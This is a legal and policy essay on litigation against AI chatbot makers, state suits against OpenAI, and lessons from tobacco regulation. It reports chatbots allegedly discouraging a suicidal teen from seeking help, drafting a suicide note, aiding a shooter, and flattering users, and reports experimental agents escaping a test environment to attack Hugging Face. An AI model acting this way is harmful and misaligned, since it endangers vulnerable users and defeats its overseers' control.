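Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case. Her son Sewell Setzer killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. That October she sued the company behind the app and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. In January 2026 both agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, but other plaintiffs can cite an early ruling by the judge.

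The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes his conversations with ChatGPT, as reported in his parents' lawsuit. The chatbot told him that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings" and allegedly wrote his suicide note. When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in view so that someone would stop him, it asked him not to.

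Some plaintiffs are suing over their own injuries. A Californian with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Florida pastor says the chatbot's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

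Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in early June. By mid-October there were dozens of private suits, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California has grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding, the same procedure that led to the Los Angeles trial of Meta and Google. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen cases before adding four more on 14 October. Lawyers who bring that many cases can reuse their evidence, which the small practices that first sued the cigarette makers could rarely do.

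### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product or speech

Section 230, the social media companies' main defence, fits chatbots badly because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, and Character.AI didn't raise it against Garcia. A company might still succeed with it if a chatbot only repeats a passage from a website.

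A Munich court similarly treated an AI summary as Google's own content under German law, Techdirt reported in July 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. The court attributed the summary to Google because none of the sources Google listed made that connection, and it issued a temporary injunction against the summary.

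Character.AI argued in its defense against Garcia that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to treat those words as speech at that stage, because the companies had not explained why text that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also let Garcia bring product liability claims over faults in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not over ideas its characters expressed. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

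Design will be hard to separate from ideas when the complaint is about what ChatGPT told someone. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. OpenAI can argue that bad medical advice from a chatbot is no different. Plaintiffs can answer that no publisher writes a new page for each reader, remembers what he said last month and adjusts the book to please him. Plaintiffs therefore focus on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, because it is a design fault that doesn't depend on any one sentence the chatbot wrote.

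Disclaimers have already helped OpenAI win one defamation suit. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. Warnings on cigarette packets similarly helped tobacco companies defend themselves in court.

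### Where a family's case can fail

A family must prove that OpenAI's carelessness, or a defect in ChatGPT, was a substantial factor in the death. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit much as cigarette makers used to respond to smokers who sued. It said that Adam had broken its rules, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that he had been suicidal before he began using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

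American courts long treated suicide as the dead person's own act, so no one else had legally caused it. Many now make an exception when the defendant could foresee the suicide and had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital does. A chatbot company would argue that it had no such duty, but it could hardly deny that it foresaw the danger. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

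That figure also helps the company. With so many users at risk, some would have killed themselves whatever ChatGPT told them, and ChatGPT may have talked others out of suicide. A list of deaths therefore can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. But a family that sues doesn't have to show that, and it has better evidence than most plaintiffs suing social media companies. Kaley's lawyers had to reconstruct what years of scrolling had done to her, while the Raines have a written record of what the chatbot told their son and when.

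Causation is harder to prove when the user attacks somebody else. In 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot two people dead and injured six. According to the state of Florida, ChatGPT had told him how many victims would attract national attention, when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his handgun. A victim's widow is suing OpenAI. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that a woman's delusions about her husband grew as she talked to ChatGPT, and that it then wrote her a plan to murder him.

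Courts usually hold the criminal responsible, and gun makers relied on that principle for years. To hold a company liable, a plaintiff has to show that it could foresee the crime and should have acted. Any one of Ikner's questions might have come from a nervous student or a novelist, so the case against OpenAI depends on the sequence of questions and on whether a reasonable company would have built a system to detect it.

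### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, became the first state official to sue OpenAI. Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January. Four of Uthmeier's ten counts rely on the state's consumer-protection law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. He is also suing Sam Altman personally, alleging that Altman released the model GPT-4o without enough safety review.

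In its deception claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertising misrepresented how ChatGPT behaves. The company told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". As evidence to the contrary, Florida cites the Raine and Ikner conversations and a study in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically gave the researchers a brief warning and then a detailed plan for taking drugs, starving themselves or injuring themselves.

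Such tests show what answers ChatGPT could give, but not how often real teenagers got them. Florida also cites a four-week study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier. Lonely people may talk to it more, however, and the same uncertainty about cause and effect weakens many studies of social media. The complaint has few internal documents. Some of the most embarrassing lines, from the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came out in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against the company. They are about making money and hardly mention safety.

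To prove a design defect, Florida argues that ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. It also argues that the dangers outweigh the benefits, pointing out that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite saying that AI could cause human extinction. Its third argument is that a safer design was possible. Its main example is a chatbot without the harmful features, but it will need a more specific design, such as a system that ends a conversation about suicide and alerts a parent. OpenAI's later safety features may help, because courts often let plaintiffs use a later improvement to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

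The consumer-protection counts are easier to prove. Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, and each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion, and Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. OpenAI can reply that a phrase like "core to our mission" is too vague to mislead anyone and that it warns users about mistakes. The promise to parents puts the company at greater legal risk because it is more specific.

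Florida also wants damages, an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the risks, and a ban on collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In September it asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, according to a Reuters report cited in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. This request goes far beyond anything the states obtained from Meta. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to show other plaintiffs how to bring similar cases and legislators what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

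### Twelve states against OpenAI

| Filed in 2026 | State | Attorney general's party | Main accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Republican | Harm to users, deception, children's data |
| 14 October | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Republican | Deception about safety, harm to minors, children's data, escaped agents |
| 14 October | Arizona | Democratic | As above |
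| 23 October | Texas | Republican | Harmful advice, addictiveness to children |
| 16 November | California | Democratic | Escaped agents, weak safeguards |
| 17 November | Oregon | Democratic | Endangering children, misleading parents |

The eight states that sued on 14 October share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the states filed separately so that each could try its case before a local jury. State laws also differ. Montana relies partly on a privacy law that restricts features designed to keep minors online. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older people, and Arizona objects to ChatGPT giving medical, legal and accounting advice without a licence.

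The eight states want penalties, deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specified safeguards. Texas also named Altman as a defendant, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). That is more than five times the penalty a New Mexico jury imposed on Meta over child safety.

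OpenAI responds that it has built better protections for young people than many of its competitors. In August, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger limits and parental controls. The allegations may all date from before then, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report. If so, the new version weakens the case for a court order more than the case for penalties. But Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October and said some of its protections didn't work as intended.

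OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average has little bearing on the lawsuits, which mostly concern the few who talk to it for hours.

The coalition of twelve states suing OpenAI is much smaller than the one against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general of both parties sued Meta, and 47 states joined the 2026 settlement. Nine of the twelve OpenAI plaintiffs have Republican attorneys general. The group looked more partisan in October, when its only Democrat was Arizona's attorney general. Two of its largest members, Texas and Florida, stayed out of the Meta settlement.

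OpenAI may face a greater threat than the number of states suggests. More than a third of Americans live in these twelve states, which all sued in less than six months. Six months after Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994, only Minnesota and West Virginia had followed. The states that sued Meta first investigated it together for about two years. More states could join the twelve, since 44 attorneys general warned AI companies in a joint letter in August 2025 that they would hold them accountable for knowingly harming children. But OpenAI may find it harder than Meta did to end the litigation with one agreement, because the states are in separate courts and don't all want the same thing.

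### California and the escaped agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and carried out the attack. It involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta says the company has since admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

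California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Bonta accuses the company of removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and of missing signs, weeks earlier, that agents had escaped. He also says it responded to his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. He wants penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to end the danger.

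OpenAI told the Associated Press in October that it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. The figure of 80 could still be right, because most losses of control may have been minor. Part of Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI won't release enough detail for anyone to check.

The defences that protect companies in chatbot lawsuits are weak here. Breaking into a computer is neither protected speech nor content provided by someone else. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the experimental models, so OpenAI can't blame the victim as it blamed Adam Raine. There was also no criminal user whose decision might break the chain of causation.

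Bonta's deception claim should also be fairly simple. He alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its tests under strict control, and he has to show that this assurance was likely to mislead them. California's attorney general can bring such a claim without proving that anyone lost money, although a private plaintiff cannot.

The nuisance claim is harder to prove. Bonta must show a substantial interference with the public's rights that affected a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can argue that the attack injured one company, which can sue for its own losses. Bonta points to later incidents involving other websites, software databases and foreign health records, but much of his case concerns possible future harm. A court can order an end to a nuisance before it hurts anybody, but only if the harm is likely enough. California's courts have accepted broader nuisance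 claims than courts in Oklahoma and Ohio, which rejected such claims against opioid companies.

Nuisance law may appeal to Bonta because hacking law might not cover an attack by AI agents that nobody intended. According to Techdirt, a federal appeals court held in the summer of 2026 that the federal hacking law treats a person as the one gaining access when an AI agent enters a computer. But that law punishes intentional access, so if nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, perhaps nobody broke it. Claims based on carelessness or public danger don't require such intent.

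Several of the October suits added complaints about agents to their consumer claims. Iowa's suit includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing, and Arizona argues that the company deceived consumers by hiding the incidents. Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse". That phrase may help justify an order restricting tests, though it won't help Idaho prove that OpenAI misled a parent.

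Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three companies during security tests, according to the same Techdirt article. All twelve states have nonetheless sued only OpenAI, which lends some support to OpenAI's complaint that policy should "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The Federal Trade Commission's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic were more than 50 pages each and covered marketing and privacy as well as safety, Zweifel-Keegan reports, citing Axios. The commission may be better placed than most plaintiffs to act on harm before it happens. Under federal law, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The commission would still need evidence that harm was likely, and an investigation can end without an accusation.

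### The suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups announced a lawsuit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX) from developing advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

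The first obstacle for plaintiffs is standing, the rule that they must have a personal stake in the case. In federal court, they would need to show an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendants caused, and that a court order could remedy. The Supreme Court accepted in 2021 that an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction. But it held in 2024 that a group can't acquire standing just by spending money to oppose something.

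California's state courts are more flexible than federal courts about who can sue. They have let an organisation sue under the state's unfair-competition law because it diverted staff time to deal with a company's conduct. But a private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, so private groups may have no right to sue over a danger that threatens everyone equally. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't face this obstacle, because he sues on behalf of the public.

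The groups would then have to prove that the danger is real and that the five companies are responsible for it. AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks, but a biological attack would also need a human attacker, whom the companies could blame. The best evidence might be the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's testimony to the Senate about biological weapons. The companies could call experts who put the risk much lower, and a judge would have to decide which assessment to believe without any deaths as evidence.

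Even a judge who believed the warnings might hesitate over the remedy. An order against five American companies would leave their competitors free to continue, including Chinese developers whose best models are only months behind, so the defendants could argue that it would barely reduce the danger. The order would also stop work on useful products. The New Mexico judge who found that Meta had harmed children let the company keep infinite scroll, partly because he didn't want to put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

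Opponents of nuclear power did better at licensing hearings, where companies had to show that their plants were safe, than in court, where residents near Three Mile Island couldn't prove that radiation had caused their illnesses. No American regulator licenses advanced AI models, so Public Citizen and its partners have to prove the danger themselves.

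## What the tobacco comparison implies for AI laws

The closest tobacco precedent for a national AI law is a 1997 deal that never took effect. That June, the cigarette makers offered to pay $368.5 billion and accept federal regulation if Congress would limit the lawsuits against them. The companies withdrew their support after the Senate rewrote the terms, and the Senate then failed to pass a bill. Congress now faces a comparable choice over AI, although this time the states would mainly give up the power to write their own rules, not the power to sue.

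### The bargain of June 1997

Thirty-nine attorneys general announced the proposal on 20 June 1997 (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 1997). Lawyers who had brought class actions (single cases covering many people) joined them. *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) summarised the terms for members of Congress. The companies would pay $10 billion at once, then annual sums rising from $8.5 billion to $15 billion. The FDA would gain clear authority over tobacco. If underage smoking didn't fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten, the companies would owe fines of up to $2 billion a year.

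In return, Congress would end the states' suits and all class actions, and ban new ones. Individual smokers could still sue, but not for punitive damages over the companies' past conduct. The industry's total damages in any year could not exceed a third of that year's payment, or about $5 billion once the payments reached their full size.

The proposal "reaffirms individuals' right of access to the courts", according to its text, reprinted in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997). That right was less useful than it sounds, because the companies had beaten individual smokers for forty years by outspending them, and it took class actions and punitive damages to make a case worth a lawyer's money.

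Public health officials disliked the limits on the FDA, which would have had to show that cutting nicotine would not create a black market. In its *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement*, the libertarian Cato Institute objected to a large new government programme and to the limits on lawsuits, which it considered a breach of due process. Meanwhile, Minnesota's case was exposing damaging company documents. Redhead and Austin-Lane noted that these documents made legislators less willing to protect the industry.

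### How the McCain bill failed

John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, turned the proposal into a bill that the Commerce Committee approved 19 to 1 on 1 April 1998. It raised the cost to at least $516 billion and replaced the general ban on class actions with a yearly cap on damages, at first $6.5 billion and later $8 billion. R.J. Reynolds's chief executive said his company would oppose the bill, and the industry withdrew from the talks, as Oncology News International's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* reported.

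Senators went further on 21 May, voting 61 to 37 against setting aside an amendment on the industry's liability, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443*. A defender of the cap had warned in the Congressional Record (1998) that removing it would mean much higher costs for taxpayers and consumers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* reported that the cap was gone by June, so the companies had nothing left to gain from the bill.

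Tobacco companies spent $40 million or $50 million, depending on the source, on advertisements that called the tobacco bill a tax increase. According to Time's *Up in Smoke*, a poll showing voters against the bill by 57 to 34 percent then circulated among Republican senators. The industry had paid for part of the poll, and the questions were slanted. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky told the majority leader, Trent Lott, that the industry would run advertisements defending Republicans accused of killing the bill.

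On 17 June the bill won 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed to end debate. Fourteen Republicans supported it and two Democrats opposed it, according to Oncology News International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* linked senators' votes to the tobacco money they had received. Money may have changed some votes, but senators from tobacco states had other reasons to oppose the bill, and companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

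Mike Moore, who had filed Mississippi's suit, blamed partisan politics and "overreaching". He said the states would have to go back to suing one by one. Five months later, 46 of them settled without Congress. They could do this because they gave up only their own claims and those of their cities and counties.

| | June 1997 proposal | McCain bill on reaching the Senate floor | November 1998 settlement |
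|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | At least $516 billion | About $206 billion |
| Private class actions | Banned | Pending addiction cases settled, new addiction claims banned | Unaffected |
| Yearly limit on damages | A third of the annual payment | $8 billion, later removed | None |
| FDA authority | Yes, with limits | Yes, broader | None |
| Act of Congress needed | Yes | Yes | No |

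The companies agreed to pay the states about $240 billion, including the four that settled separately. That was roughly two-thirds of their 1997 offer. The FDA didn't get authority over tobacco until 2009. But smokers kept rights that the 1997 deal would have taken away. Many of those who later won verdicts in Florida relied on findings from a class action that the deal would have ended.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

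As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Supporters of preemption have since tried other ways to achieve it.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge them; denies some broadband funds to states with "onerous" laws |
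| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Would suspend state laws on AI development for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with a federal scheme |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state obligations on developers in three areas |

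A president can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this point against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration can pressure states without a statute. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it and before any court ruled. The privacy group says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already been arguing over the law for two years, so the suits may not have been decisive.

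In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. It combined the three-year suspension with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

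The sponsors then took out the part on the most advanced models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, but they could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions on their own purchases.

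California and New York have the most to lose, because their laws cover many of the same subjects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

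Whether these laws would survive depends partly on what "new" means in the federal bill. If it means "passed after this act", both laws would probably stand. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Somebody would then have to decide which law is more protective, which could be hard if a state law were stricter about reporting but weaker about audits.

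The bill expires with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can still veto a bill that he thinks leaves the states too much power.

### What the companies want and what they spend

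Large AI companies generally say they want one national standard. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead of separate state rules. Anthropic endorsed California's bill the next month, though it said federal rules would be better.

The AI industry has funded opposing sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which favours a national standard over state laws, is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public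 First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The same month *The New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

Those sums, committed before most of the election campaign, already exceed the cigarette makers' $40 million advertising campaign of 1998, which would cost about $80 million today. But the tobacco companies all spent their money to defeat a single bill. AI companies have spread theirs over many races and partly cancelled one another out, so their spending is weaker evidence of what Congress will do.

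### The White House accord

The Trump administration has offered voluntary commitments as an alternative to regulation. On 29 September 2026, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

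The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company must now set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they agree on the standards to be audited.

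The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and it sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The 1997 tobacco proposal also relied on voluntary promises, but the cigarette makers would have signed them as an enforceable contract and repeated them in court orders. They would also have given up any claim that the promises violated their constitutional rights.

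An unenforceable promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models, and that is untrue, a state could sue it for deception. The federal government treated the Frank Statement of 1954, also a voluntary promise, as the first of the cigarette makers' frauds. But it did so only half a century later, and a company can avoid the risk of such a suit by promising very little.

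### Keeping state lawsuits alive

Tobacco's history supports leaving state lawsuits in place until a federal standard exists. The states' suits produced the money and many of the documents while Congress produced nothing. An early federal law can do lasting damage. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the 1965 law requiring warnings on cigarette packets benefited cigarette makers most, because it stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. Congress did not lift that ban on state and local restrictions until 2009. Gun makers have had immunity under federal law since 2005. No federal law prevented states from requiring cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, and they did so while the industry was blocking action in Washington.

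The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect the twelve states' suits against OpenAI, since it preserves general laws and those suits rely mostly on consumer-protection and nuisance law. A legislator could support preempting state AI statutes without preempting state lawsuits, or the reverse.

Companies can reasonably answer that a model is the same everywhere. A cigarette maker could follow different rules on shop displays in Ohio and Texas, but if an Iowa judge halts OpenAI's advanced testing, the company has to stop it nationwide. A judge in another state might issue a conflicting order. State officials may also care more about winning a large settlement than about safety, and how states used the tobacco money does little to ease that concern.

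This is a good argument against letting fifty courts supervise how companies develop AI. It is much weaker against penalties for deceiving a state's residents, which don't require the company to build a different model. The 1997 proposal would have similarly let states go beyond the federal minimum on sales to minors and smoking in public places, while keeping manufacturing standards largely uniform. Congress could do the same for AI by reserving orders about training and testing for a federal regulator and letting states keep their claims for money. Until that regulator exists, though, barring state courts from issuing those orders would leave nobody able to issue them.

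### Requiring companies to disclose safety findings

The 1997 proposal would have required cigarette makers to disclose all their unpublished laboratory research on health, past and future. A company that hid health research from the FDA could have been fined up to $10 million per violation, ten times the largest penalty for makers of other drugs and devices. Three judges would have settled disputes over papers the companies wanted to withhold as legally privileged.

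The AI laws require less disclosure than tobacco law does. California makes companies publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, but the companies write the summaries themselves. If they also had to hand over the underlying results, a regulator could check the summaries, and plaintiffs would not have to spend decades finding out what the companies knew, as plaintiffs suing cigarette makers did.

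But mandatory disclosure could make things worse if companies responded by doing less research. A developer that never tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon has no alarming results to report, so disclosure laws have to require the tests too. Some results would also be dangerous to publish, which was not a problem with cigarette research. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone repeat it. Companies could send these results to a regulator in confidence and publish a version without the dangerous details, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

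Companies will also say, sometimes through other groups, that disclosure exposes trade secrets. *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of Philip Morris's campaign against ingredient disclosure in Massachusetts, found that the company polled the public to see which other industries it could most effectively draw into the fight. Legislators who hear objections from a trade association should ask whether a company recruited it.

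### Rules for children and rules for catastrophe

Cigarette laws often began with children, because the argument that adults may take their own risks doesn't apply to them. AI laws seem likely to begin with children too. The December 2025 executive order directed officials drafting a national standard to leave state child-safety laws alone, and the FRONTIER Act also preserves protections for minors. The states suing OpenAI have mostly focused their cases on teenagers.

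California's record counts against the prediction that legislators have to deal with children's safety before catastrophic risk. Its governor signed the law on catastrophic risk on 29 September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots, with special protections for minors, two weeks later. New York passed its catastrophic-risk law the same year.

But the two kinds of law require different things. California's chatbot law changes how a product behaves, for example by requiring a response when a user talks about suicide. The laws on catastrophic risk mostly require companies to write plans and report incidents. The prediction may therefore hold for rules that restrict what companies can build or sell, since legislators can cite a teenager's death but not an AI catastrophe.

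Starting with children also risks letting Congress avoid broader regulation. In 1998, Republican leaders who opposed McCain's bill promised a narrower one on teenage smoking and drugs, which let them reject broad regulation while still appearing to protect children. Congress could similarly pass a law on teenagers and chatbots and claim to have dealt with AI.

### How to treat industry support

Companies that support regulation usually want something from it, but legislators may still need their support. The 1998 McCain bill failed by three votes after the industry turned against it. The 2009 law passed with Philip Morris's backing, but Congress had also changed from Republican control of both chambers to large Democratic majorities in both.

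Philip Morris supported regulation in general but contested the clauses that would reduce its sales. It hoped the government would take over responsibility for informing smokers of the risks, according to an internal 1998 legal paper quoted by Glantz and colleagues. In 2001 the company's lawyers and executives kept a spreadsheet comparing each tobacco bill with the standards in an expert report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. They objected to one bill because it might stop the company from advertising a product as less risky.

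In August 2026 Public Citizen accused AI companies of the same kind of double dealing, for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)). The charge fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, since Anthropic supported California's law and OpenAI looked for a way around it.

Calling industry support "self-interested" is arguably useless, because it is true of every company on every bill. The clauses a company asks for are better evidence of how far to trust it. A developer that accepts audits and asks for nothing in return deserves more trust than one that accepts them in exchange for an end to state laws.

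Legislators also have to decide how much to concede to companies. Glantz and colleagues thought supporters of the 2009 law gave Philip Morris too much because they had negotiated its basic terms years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to stay in power. The McCain bill shows the risk of conceding too little. Its supporters raised the price and removed the companies' protection from lawsuits, the bill failed, and the country waited eleven more years for FDA authority. Nobody knows whether the 1997 deal would have saved more lives than the lawsuits it would have ended.

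### Where cigarettes are a poor guide

Health officials wanted fewer people to smoke, so the 1997 proposal could set a target for reducing teenage smoking and fine companies that missed it. Few governments want to reduce AI use overall. AI helps with medical research, programming and schoolwork, and a rule that made every use more expensive would discourage good uses along with bad ones. Cars and medicines are better models for legislators, because governments regulate them for safety while expecting people to keep using them.

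Governments also buy AI, and they compete with each other over it as they never did over cigarettes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is one of the chairs of the task force behind the White House accord, and his job gives him reasons to want both safe models and powerful ones. A government that depends on a company may hesitate to punish it, as the states did in 2003 when Philip Morris's payments to them were at risk. But a government that is a large customer can also require safety tests as a condition of a contract, and the FRONTIER Act would let states continue to do so.

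The 1998 settlement worked because four companies sold almost all American cigarettes and the states could make smaller ones comply. The 1997 proposal would have required any manufacturer that didn't join to set aside 150 percent of its share of most of the payments. That approach gives little control over open models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales to tax, and it may be in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Once thousands of people have copies, no company can recall them. Plaintiffs could sue whoever misused or modified the model, but those people may be hard to find and unable to pay.

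Most importantly, compensation comes after the harm. Compensation from tobacco companies could at least pay for treating the next smoker. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, no payment would undo it, and the company responsible might no longer exist to pay.

### Whether liability can prevent a disaster

Defenders of liability reply that it also works before anyone is hurt. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, and insurers may refuse to cover the company unless it takes precautions. Lawsuits also don't require a regulator to know in advance which precautions are best, which is an advantage when companies understand their systems better than officials do.

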